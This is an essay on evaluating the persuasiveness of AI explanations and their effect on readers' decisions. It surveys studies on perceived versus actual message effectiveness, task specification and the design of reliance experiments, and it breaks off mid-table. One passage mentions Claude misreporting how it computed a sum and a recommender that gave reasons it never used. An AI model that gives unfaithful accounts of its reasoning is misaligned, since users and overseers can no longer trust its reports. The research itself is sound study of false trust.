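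The grader's 72% agreement with the majority vote isn't directly comparable to the 56% agreement between individual people, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks and is easier to match. A fairer test in the same study removed one person at a time and compared how often that person and the grader each agreed with everyone else. In 84.1% of comparisons, the grader agreed with the others at least as often as the removed person did. A language model therefore does well as a replacement for one more worker. The grader was also more accurate on pairs where people agreed more strongly.

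Dementaviciute and colleagues also reran the task with fifteen newer models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. They told each model which argument to defend, so they could keep pairs on which models disagreed. GPT-4o then compared each explanation with one that GPT-4 had written. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.65 with a measure of general capability that combined tests of knowledge and instruction-following. So a model's ranking depends in good part on its general capability, at least when GPT-4o is the judge.

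A grader can agree with people's opinions and still misjudge what changes their minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online debates in which the person who started the discussion confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. Elaraby and colleagues' workers had no chance to report such changes. Models and people responded to the same strong cues but differed on finer ones. New content and assertive language influenced people more, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain surface formatting. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

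### The choice that no worker made

The workers knew which argument each model had recommended and judged how well the explanation defended it. Nobody asked them which argument they would have recommended, before or after reading the explanation, and no group saw the two arguments without an explanation. The study therefore measured only perceived persuasiveness. Elaraby and colleagues leave user acceptance of the models' choices to future work.

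The 30 argument pairs would have been a poor test of influence. If the annotators and nine models all preferred the same argument, most readers probably would too, and an explanation cannot persuade someone who already agrees. Palta and colleagues came closer to testing influence by measuring how arguments for and against an answer changed people's ratings of its plausibility.

Elaraby and colleagues define persuasiveness as the ability to justify a recommendation convincingly, and they hope it will make users accept recommendations more readily. Whether convincing explanations have this effect is an empirical question. Communication researchers have studied a version of this question for years because they need to choose advertisements for health campaigns before the campaigns begin.

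### Does a persuasive-sounding message persuade?

Campaign designers often show draft messages to members of the target audience, ask how convincing each one is, and run the one with the highest ratings. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, tested the assumption behind this practice by combining 40 results from earlier research. The correlation between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes was 0.41, after a correction for measurement error:

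corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of ratings × reliability of attitude measure)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting an observed correlation of 0.33 would raise it to 0.33/0.8, or 0.41. The corrected figure estimates the correlation researchers would find using measures without error. Even then, ratings would account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the ratings were valuable for planning campaigns, but they also raised the possibility of bias and left open whether the ratings affect attitudes or attitudes affect the ratings.

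The causal direction matters because people tend to find a message convincing when they already agree with it. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), Dillard, Shen and Vail tested the direction in five studies, each with 119 to 237 people, using messages that included appeals to fear and public service announcements. All five studies supported the view that judging a message effective leads to persuasion, not the reverse. However, the first two measured everything at one time and compared how well rival causal models fitted the data. A good fit makes a causal explanation more credible but cannot show which event came first. The fifth study was an experiment, so it provides better evidence, although it used only two announcements.

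### Predicting people or predicting messages

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objects that these correlations don't show whether the message with the higher rating will have the larger effect, which is what a campaign designer wants to know. They show only that people who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it promotes.

Persuasiveness ratings can correlate strongly with changes in readers' support for an answer and still rank two explanations in the wrong order. In an invented example, three readers rate explanation A at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, and their support for the answer rises by 1, 3 and 5 points. Three other readers rate explanation B at 3, 5 and 7, and their support rises by 2, 4 and 6 points. Across all six readers, ratings and changes in support have a correlation of 0.83. But A has the higher average rating (6 versus 5) and the smaller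 average rise in support (3 points versus 4), so a developer who relied on the correlation and picked A would get the less persuasive explanation.

O'Keefe also suggests how a correlation across people could arise without any persuasion. A smoker who already plans to quit is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and is also likely to quit. A committed smoker will probably dismiss the same advertisement and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisement had no effect on either smoker. He cites many studies in which people's habits and attitudes before seeing a message were related to how they rated it.

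His 2018 review covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. In the 35 studies for which he could calculate it, the correlation between how the messages ranked on ratings and how they ranked on effects averaged −0.05, or practically zero.

The ratings were more accurate when they clearly separated two messages. If the difference in ratings was statistically significant, or larger than the median difference in the review, the higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 64% to 67% of cases, significantly better than chance. A clear difference is therefore some evidence of which message is more effective, though it is wrong about a third of the time, and a narrow difference is very little evidence.

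### The case for ratings

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) asked people how persuasive advertisements were, and it defends the use of such ratings. Its main evidence is a randomised trial in which 1,514 American adolescents who were open to vaping watched either vaping-prevention advertisements or neutral videos about vaping over three weeks.

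At the first visit, participants rated the advertisements higher than the neutral videos. At the last visit, those who had seen the advertisements were less open to vaping, averaging 2.18 on a four-point scale compared with 2.36 for the others. Higher ratings at the first visit were also associated with less openness to vaping throughout the trial. Ratings of the expected effect, such as how much an advertisement discouraged the viewer from vaping, predicted openness much better than ratings of the advertisement itself, such as whether it grabbed attention.

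The trial is good evidence that ratings can distinguish a professional campaign from a neutral video, but it offers less evidence that they can help with the harder task of choosing between two serious alternatives. Some participants saw advertisements about damage to health, which got significantly higher ratings than the advertisements about addiction that others saw, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their openness to vaping at the end. The researchers treated the three advertisements that each person saw as a group, and acknowledge that they could not test single messages. O'Keefe's objection therefore still holds, despite the claim that trials like this one are evidence against it.

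A survey of 1,128 teenagers, conducted for a national anti-smoking campaign, better addresses his alternative explanation. Researchers questioned the teenagers in five rounds, about eight months apart, and adjusted for stable differences between them. When a teenager's ratings of the campaign's advertisements rose, that teenager's belief in what the campaign promoted tended to grow stronger by the next round. Changes in beliefs also predicted later changes in ratings. A permanent readiness to agree cannot explain this pattern, so ratings probably capture something about persuasion. But because ratings and beliefs influence each other, any correlation from a single survey is hard to interpret. Also, the analysis followed people's general opinion of the campaign rather than the success of particular advertisements.

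Joseph Cappella and colleagues instead use a group's average rating of a message to predict individuals' responses. One person's prior agreement has little influence on an average across many people, so this removes most of the bias that worries O'Keefe. O'Keefe replies that in one of these studies each participant saw four advertisements before answering questions about quitting, so the effects of individual advertisements can't be compared.

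The evidence on both sides comes from health campaigns, and explanations of an AI system's answers may work differently. An anti-smoking advertisement is better the more it persuades, but an explanation should persuade only when the answer is right.

Research on persuasion by language models already treats ratings of perceived effectiveness as second best. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel used the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour from each of seven studies. They used ratings of perceived effectiveness only when nothing better was available, because people may overstate a message's effect when the situation is hypothetical or when they want to give a socially acceptable answer.

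*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a later study by O'Keefe, compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So a designer of anti-smoking messages who cannot wait to see whether people quit can ask about their own attitudes or intentions after they have seen a message, and compare the answers between messages. For Elaraby and colleagues' task, the equivalent would be to ask workers which of the two arguments they would recommend themselves. This would be a better measure than asking which explanation is more persuasive, and would take no longer.

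## Defining the task before measuring persuasiveness

Asking people which argument they would recommend measures persuasion among those people, on that topic and with that choice in front of them. Other readers might respond differently to the same explanations. The case for fixing these details in advance has three steps:

1. Persuasion relates a text to a claim, a reader, the reader's starting belief and a decision.
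2. Changing any of these can change which of two texts persuades more.
3. A score that leaves them open is therefore no guide to which explanation to use.

The first step follows from the definition of actual persuasiveness as a change, because the size of a change depends on where the reader starts. Joshi and colleagues built this into their measure of usefulness. Five people answered each question, read an explanation and answered again, and the majority answers determined its category:

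useful = wrong before, right after

not useful = wrong after

unsure = right before and after

The same explanation can count as "useful" for people who start out wrong and "unsure" for people who start out right. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, 20% of GPT-3's explanations were useful, 26% were not useful and 54% were unsure. On a set of school science questions, 16% were useful, 54% were not useful and 30% were unsure. "Not useful" covers both people who were misled and people who were wrong all along, so the measure cannot distinguish explanations that mislead people from those that fail to help them.

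An explanation can change a belief without moving it past the threshold that would change a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations by how much they improve a stated decision, and give the example of a doctor considering a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a fixed amount in between. If skipping scores 0.5, the doctor should order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%, so an explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 30% to 45% doesn't change the decision. If skipping scored 0.4, the same explanation would lead to a biopsy.

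### How often the better message changes

Starting beliefs could also change which approach works best. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a chapter on persuasion, suggests that people whose beliefs conflict with a message may argue against it and resent the attempt to persuade them. For these people, messages aimed at their beliefs may work better than messages aimed at attitudes or behaviour. The chapter presents this pattern as hypothetical and doesn't show that the ranking of approaches actually reverses.

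*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence. It reanalysed 30 earlier reviews, which covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each review compared two options for a single writing choice, such as whether to tell a story. The difference in persuasiveness was expressed as a correlation, where 0 means that both options worked equally well. The median of the 30 reviews' average correlations was about 0.10, which is comparable in size to a three-point difference in IQ scores.

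The effects also varied a great deal between studies. A confidence interval, the range researchers usually report, shows where the average effect probably lies. A writer about to choose a message needs a prediction interval, which shows where the effect in a new, similar study would probably lie. Roughly:

95% prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(variance of effects between studies + squared standard error of the average)

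More studies shrink the standard error but not the variance between studies. For example, 165 studies compared messages about what people gain by acting with messages about what they lose by not acting. The confidence interval is narrow, from −0.003 to 0.035, but the prediction interval runs from −0.15 to 0.18.

| Design choice | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covering both sides instead of one | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
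| Telling a story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong instead of weak threats | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Stating the conclusion | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Strong instead of weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More instead of less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include both positive and negative values, so the option that is more persuasive on average could be less persuasive next time. The two exceptions are for providing more evidence and for a sales technique that words a request oddly, for instance by stating a price in pennies, and then presents it as a bargain. Even weak arguments could sometimes beat strong ones. If the effects follow a bell curve, the figures for stories imply that a non-narrative message would persuade more than a story in about one case in five.

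These reversals fit the claim that the better text depends on the task, but they don't isolate the cause. Studies with different topics and audiences also used different messages. A story might do worse in one study because the readers were different or because it was dull.

In the argument-ranking study by Elaraby and colleagues, contrast with the rejected option was the best predictor of a high rank. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, it made almost no difference to usefulness, as explanations had an estimated 35.1% probability of being useful with contrast and 34.5% without it. Novelty was more common in Elaraby's high-ranking explanations, but in Joshi's study it was associated with a lower probability of usefulness, 32.9% compared with 36.8%. These probabilities consider one property at a time. Explanations with six of the eight properties that Joshi and colleagues studied, including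 contrast and novelty, had about a 53% probability of being useful.

The difference between the two studies is suggestive at best, partly because they may not have measured the same thing. Elaraby's workers looked for reasons against the rejected argument. Joshi and colleagues presented contrast to their raters as "non-ambiguity", meaning roughly that the explanation clearly favours one answer. Their raters also agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.15 and 0.42 for the three models' explanations.

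Joshi and colleagues came closer to a direct test by keeping the explanations the same and changing the question. One explanation gave the areas of the Moscow Kremlin (68 acres) and Disneyland (85 acres) to show that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. People could then use it to answer a reworded version of the original question, a question with the opposite answer (is the Kremlin bigger?), or a question about something else that needed similar reasoning. On the first two kinds, "unsure" explanations helped about as much as "useful" ones, or more. On the third kind, they helped less. The ranking of the two groups depended on the kind of question, although the groups also differed in how much people knew at the start.

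### Two objections from the same data

If effects are unpredictable because researchers have left the task vague, specifying it in more detail should make them larger and more consistent. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested this by looking at results under particular conditions, such as printed messages only, or satirical humour for an audience with little involvement in the topic. The share of prediction intervals that included both positive and negative values was 93% with no conditions fixed, 97% with one and 99% with two. Choosing the most favourable condition for each design choice raised the average correlation by a median of only 0.06, and choosing the most favourable pair raised it by 0.07.

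The evidence for this is limited. Only 15 of the 30 design choices had enough studies to examine one condition, and only nine had enough for two. Two design choices supplied 135 of the 214 results that involved two conditions. The conditions were also ones that reviewers could easily identify from a research report. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler conditions, such as how risky people think a behaviour is, might matter more, or that researchers might need to fix three, four or six conditions at once.

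Still, the result means that a developer cannot describe a task in a few words and look up which style of explanation will persuade. Specifying the task is useful because it lets the developer test the actual explanations on the right readers and the right decision. Such a test is harder to avoid if broad descriptions predict so little.

The choice between explanations may matter even though the averages are small, because an average near zero can come from large effects in opposite directions, as the interval for strong threats shows. The reviews also compared messages that argued for the same thing and differed in one planned respect, whereas two explanations can differ in many ways at once, and one of them may defend a wrong answer. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures don't measure how persuasive either message is, since the difference between two highly effective messages can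 be zero.

### How exactly to specify the decision

O'Keefe's review of 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, is the best evidence that the argument is overstated. Messages' relative effectiveness was similar whichever outcome researchers measured, so changing the outcome need not change which message is judged more effective. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. If this also holds for explanations, a film service can compare them by asking people what they intend to watch.

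However, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in this research are steps towards one goal, whereas an explanation should persuade only when the answer is right. An explanation that strengthens people's intention to accept an answer will probably also increase acceptance, but people may then accept wrong answers too. The 317 studies therefore justify some freedom in how developers measure progress towards a goal, but they do not justify substituting one goal for another.

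### When a general ranking is enough

A developer does not need to specify the task if one explanation is better for every task. The biopsy example shows why this is uncommon. Suppose half of the patients have the disease, and the doctor can see an explanation of type A or type B. Type A mentions a decisive sign that appears in half of the patients with the disease and in nobody else. Type B mentions a weaker sign that correctly indicates whether a patient has the disease in 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't.

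If skipping the biopsy is worth 0.5, a doctor who uses the information perfectly will average 0.625 with type A and 0.65 with type B. If biopsies are riskier and skipping one is worth 0.9, the averages for the same patients and explanations are 0.925 with type A and 0.90 with type B. Type B is then worthless, because an 80% probability of disease no longer justifies a biopsy and the doctor would score 0.90 by skipping every time.

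Guo and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Blackwell to define when a general ranking holds. In Blackwell's sense, one source of information is more informative than another if an ideal decision-maker would do at least as well with it in every possible decision. For a yes-or-no question, comparing the two sources at every threshold for action is enough. This condition is demanding, but it covers only information, so an explanation could meet it and still do worse in practice because readers find it hard to follow.

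A general persuasiveness score always comes from a particular task, even when its name doesn't mention the task. Research on AI persuasion still often treats persuasiveness as a general ability, as in the 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel and the 2026 ranking of fifteen models by Dementaviciute and colleagues. In that ranking, GPT-4o compares explanations, and nobody has to decide which argument to accept.

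Such scores have legitimate uses. They can show whether new models are becoming more persuasive, which matters to people who worry about propaganda or fraud. The correlation between the 2026 ranking and general capability is useful evidence on that question. A developer can also use a general score to choose models for a more expensive test with readers, or to predict the average result of a deployment whose mix of tasks resembles the benchmark's.

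An average score across many tasks is much less useful for choosing between explanations in one task. Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 2 points across many tasks, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, model B will be better in about a third of the tasks. Reporting the spread as well as the average would at least show how large this risk is.

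### A specification to fill in

Guo and colleagues define a decision task by four parts: the possible actions, the possible true states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before the decision. An experiment with explanations also needs a description of who the readers are, what they can see, and what their decisions will be compared with. The table gives all these details for two tasks, one with a right answer and one without.

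| What to fix | Checking a factual claim | Choosing a film |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The AI's answer to this question is right | You would enjoy this film tonight |
| Cases | Questions with known answers, with the AI right as often as in real use | Films that the live system recommends and the user hasn't seen |
| Reader | Adults without special knowledge of the topic | Subscribers choosing for themselves |
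| Starting belief | Answers and confidence of a similar group that sees no AI answer | Expected enjoyment in a similar group that sees no recommendation |
| Available information | The question and the AI's answer, with no web search | Title, cast and the usual summary |
| Decision | Give a final answer | Watch the film, watch another or watch nothing |
| Comparison | The same AI answer without an explanation | The same recommendation without an explanation |
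| Success | Share of right final answers, plus acceptance of right and wrong AI answers | Satisfaction the next day across the whole group, plus acceptance |

In the factual task, the mix of right and wrong AI answers needs to be chosen carefully, because which explanation is better can depend on the AI's accuracy. The starting beliefs come from a separate group because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Joshi and colleagues instead asked the same people twice, which shows who changed their mind but may affect how willing people are to change it.

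The instructions also help define the task. Joshi and colleagues gave participants a worked example in which a person doubts that surgery can prevent an existential crisis, reads that surgery can help people find meaning in their lives, and changes the answer to yes. The researchers wanted to make sure that participants used the explanations. But the example could also have taught them to follow any explanation, whereas a person checking an AI's answer has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

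Scoring by the share of right answers treats every mistake as equally bad. This is reasonable for a trivia question but not for a claim that two medicines are safe to take together, where wrongly believing the claim could be dangerous. In that case, the developer should give that mistake a larger penalty before collecting any data. If the size of the penalty is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value across the whole range of thresholds and reporting the worst case.

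They also recommend a check before the main experiment. A sample of readers makes the decisions without explanations, and the researchers estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. If the gap is small, no explanation can help much. Guo and colleagues applied this check to two earlier experiments with quite different results.

In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it unaided, which left room for improvement. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from which words were highlighted. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and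 +1 points, and the check showed that they added little to what people could already judge for themselves. These results show that explanations can fail because people don't need them for the task, though neither study tested persuasion by fluent machine-written text.

A specification has to describe a class of cases, such as trivia questions for adults without special knowledge, because no two readers or questions are alike and a developer can't run a new experiment for each. The result is an average for that class, so it has the same weakness as a general benchmark, on a smaller scale. The developer can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as people who start out right and people who start out wrong. How finely to divide the cases depends on the number of participants and how serious a mistake would be.

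### Tasks without a right answer

Guo and colleagues' framework requires a true state, which factual questions have and matters of taste do not. A film recommendation can partly meet this requirement if the state is defined as whether a particular viewer will enjoy the film. Nobody knows this when the decision is made, but the viewer can report it afterwards.

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) proposes measuring persuasion as the change in acceptance that an explanation causes. It also proposes measuring whether the explanation gets its facts right and whether it accurately reflects how the system works. An explanation is misleading if it is persuasive but fails on either of the other two measures. In one example, the system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to someone who likes *Casino Royale*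 "because it is also in Paris", which is a factual error. In another, the system says it chose the film for its spy hero, when it had relied on the choices of other users who liked similar films.

Judging explanations only by how many people accept a recommendation would reward the wrong ones. Suppose three groups of 100 people receive the same film recommendation. Without an explanation, 40 people watch the film and 30 are glad they did. With an enthusiastic explanation, 60 watch it and 33 are glad. With a more candid one that mentions the slow first hour, 45 watch it and 38 are glad. Compared with no explanation, the enthusiastic one persuades 20 more people to watch, but only three more are glad they did and 17 more are disappointed. The candid one persuades five more people to watch, eight more are glad they did, and the number disappointed falls from ten to seven.

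These counts include everyone in each group. Comparing satisfaction only among viewers could mislead, because an explanation also affects who watches. An explanation that put off everyone except devoted fans would produce very high satisfaction among the few who watched. People who skip the film may spend the evening on something better, so a thorough study would ask all participants how satisfied they were with what they did.

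Arguments are even harder to judge. If an explanation persuades someone that bodily autonomy is the best argument against mandatory flu vaccination, no later event will show whether that belief is correct. Belief change still measures the explanation's influence, which is what a researcher studying propaganda wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the explanation left the reader better off.

Researchers could instead measure whether readers still endorse their choice a week later, after reading a good case for the other argument and learning how the AI made its recommendation. A choice they still endorse is less likely to rest on a trick of wording. But people tend to defend choices they have already made, and successful manipulation can last longer than a week. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group that chose without an explanation and then received the same additional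 information.

None of these measures suits every purpose. A film service may care most about acceptance, its subscribers about enjoying the film, and a regulator about whether people were misled. Maes and colleagues point out that system owners and content providers may have an incentive to persuade. That is a good reason to choose the success measure before seeing which explanation does best on it.

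### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues reach a similar position from their criticism of plausibility ratings. They propose judging explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take appropriate action. For decision support, they recommend experiments that compare people with and without explanations on accuracy, time, workload and how often they wrongly override the AI. They make this proposal in an opinion paper and do not test it.

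They add the condition that explanations must also be faithful, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They also argue, though, that current tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Many tests change the input slightly and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a model's answer can vary between identical runs or change because of a missing comma, so a change may reveal nothing about its reasons. A developer who accepted both claims could not confirm that any such explanation was safe to use.

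Herrewijnen and colleagues also take a less strict view for decision support, where they would treat explanations as arguments for people to evaluate instead of faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. For example, a language model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. How the model selected the evidence matters much less if the evidence is real and the doctor can check it.

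Whether an explanation must be faithful therefore depends on the decision it supports. When Claude described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59, it misreported its computation, but a reader could still use the description to check that the answer was 95. A developer trying to predict which sums Claude would get wrong could not rely on it. The same applies to the music recommender that suggested popular songs but attributed its choices to the listener's tastes in critic-style explanations. A listener who edited their profile to get different songs would be acting on a reason the system had never used. A specification should state whether readers will use the explanation to judge the answer or to predict and influence the system, because only the second requires a faithful explanation.

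## Measuring what an explanation does to a reader's decision

To measure what an explanation does to decisions, researchers assign readers at random to groups, give every group the same AI answers and vary what else each group sees. Guo and colleagues define an explanation's behavioural value as the difference between two groups:

behavioural value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

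The score is the success measure in the specification, such as the share of correct decisions. The value is negative if readers do worse with the explanation than without it.

### The comparison groups

A full experiment has four groups.

| Group | What readers see | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The question | |
| Answer alone | The question and the AI's answer | Effect of the AI's answer |
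| Placebo | The question, the answer and a fluent explanation written for a different case | Effect of seeing text |
| Explanation | The question, the answer and the explanation for this case | Effect of the explanation's content |

Without a group that sees only the AI's answer, an experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its verdict. The early fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues had this problem. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most experiments compared readers who had an explanation with readers who had none. Few added a group that decided without the AI, or a placebo.

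Lukassen and colleagues made their placebos by shuffling explanations between cases. This is practical when all the cases look alike, but it works less well for general questions, because anyone would notice if a question about fingerprints came with an explanation about Brazil's population. A better placebo for general questions would stay on topic but give no reasons, like the vacuous restatements that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline for model readers.

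### The mix of answers and the choice of readers

Researchers need to know which AI answers are right, and they need enough wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time and 25 readers judge eight answers each, only about 20 of the 200 judgments will be of wrong answers, too few to tell whether an explanation makes people accept more of them. An even mix gives 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and researchers can reweight the results afterwards to match the AI's real accuracy. But reweighting assumes that people behave the same way at both error rates, and they may treat an AI differently when half of its answers are wrong.

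Readers who already know the answer, or can look it up, don't depend on the explanation. If many of them take part, the measured effect of an explanation, whether good or misleading, will be too small. Readers also differ in how much they use evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. Every group should therefore have the same access to evidence, unless the experiment is testing access.

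Readers also need enough background to follow the explanation. However good a proof is, it can't inform someone who doesn't understand its notation. The most suitable readers can follow the explanation but couldn't have produced the answer themselves. Results from a study of such readers apply only to people like them.

### Payment and instructions

Participants paid a flat rate lose no money by accepting every AI answer and finishing early. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 studies that described what the pay consisted of, 41 mentioned base pay but no bonus.

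Paying people for accuracy can change how much AI advice affects their answers. In an experiment with 863 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when payment didn't depend on accuracy and by 11 points when it did. Most of the harm remained with payment at stake, so inattention alone doesn't explain why people follow bad advice.

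Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants who are offered a bonus also need to know which choices they have, how the researchers will score those choices and how likely each outcome is, either in general or in the case at hand. Otherwise they have to guess the goal, and their guesses will differ. Of 39 studies that concluded that people's decisions were flawed, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle.

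They also recommend using the same scoring rule for payment and analysis. If researchers pay participants a bonus for every correct judgment but assess them on how rarely they accept wrong answers, the participants are working towards a different goal from the one being assessed.

A good decision can turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if it stays dry. A reader who accepts a wrong answer may also have made the best choice given the information on the screen. Accuracy measures how decisions turned out, so before blaming the reader we need to compare their decision with the best one they could have made with that information.

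### Several judgments from each reader

Readers usually judge several answers each, because recruiting a new person for every judgment would be expensive. Some people accept nearly everything and others are suspicious, so eight judgments from one person carry less information than one judgment from each of eight people. A common approximation is:

effective number of judgments = number of judgments ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

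Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 25 people, eight judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 judgments give about as much information as 118 independent ones. Judgments of the same question can also be correlated, because everyone may believe the same convincing mistake.

A mixed-effects regression handles both by giving each reader and each question its own adjustment:

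log-odds of accepting = a + b × explanation + c × right answer + d × (explanation × right answer) + reader + question

"Explanation" is 1 when the answer comes with an explanation, and "right answer" is 1 when the answer is right; otherwise each is 0. The coefficient b is the explanation's effect on acceptance of wrong answers, and d is how much larger its effect is on right ones. If b is positive and d is zero, the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally on the log-odds scale. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with and without explanations, also separates cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

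### What to calculate from the decisions

Most of the useful measures come from three numbers: the share of right AI answers that readers accept (R), the share of wrong ones they accept (W) and the share of AI answers that are right (q). When the decision is simply whether the AI is right:

discrimination = R − W

decision accuracy = q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

false trust = (1 − q) × W ÷ [q × R + (1 − q) × W]

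False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If readers must also supply their own answer, the accuracy formula needs another term, because a reader who rejects a wrong option on a four-option question may still choose another wrong one.

Each measure can mislead when used alone. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is 90% accurate has 90% decision accuracy and only 10% false trust, but zero discrimination. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes such a person as merely complying with the system. Someone who accepts only one answer, a correct one, has zero false trust but has turned down nearly all the AI's help.

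In signal detection theory, R is the hit rate and W is the false-alarm rate. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from bias, a general readiness to say yes. Subtracting W from R gives the simplest measure of sensitivity. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses another measure, A′, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

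A reader who accepts an AI's answer may have held that view already, so acceptance alone doesn't show influence. One way to measure influence is to have readers answer before they see the AI's answer, then count how often they switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

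If readers gave no first answer, researchers can estimate how many switched to the AI's answer by comparing them with a group who worked alone, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. Suppose 40% of people working alone disagree with the AI on a question, but only 30% of those who see its answer do. Disagreement has fallen by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. The method counts any movement away from the AI as zero, so it would hide cases like GPT-4o's arguments for obvious answers, which made people doubt those answers.

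*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. For example, a reader and an AI might disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on 60. The reader follows the AI 60 times, which is the ideal number, but the AI is right in only 40 of those cases. The reader gets those 40 right, plus 20 more by rejecting the AI's answer when it is wrong. That total of 60 is the same as if the reader had always followed the AI. All 40 errors come from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI, so advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help.

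Researchers can also ask readers how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, sort such judgments into bands by confidence and compare each band with the facts:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of judgments in the band × gap between average confidence and share of answers that are right)

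If a reader is 90% confident in each of ten answers and 60% confident in each of another ten, and six in each set are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero. The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0, or 15 points. A reader can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by saying "50%" about every answer from an AI that is right half the time. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also calculate the chance that a random right answer received more confidence than a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination.

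### Five groups and eight exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) followed much of this design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but were unlikely to solve the problems. One problem was an integral that requires a symmetry trick and then integration by parts.

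Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants received $3 plus a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers do not report telling participants that half of the answers were wrong, which Hullman and colleagues would count as missing information.

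DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, solved the problems. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer only;
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace, the raw text it wrote before answering;
- the answer and a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, for which DeepSeek V3 had to explain in up to 250 words why the answer was correct;
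- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not.

| Readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Decision accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
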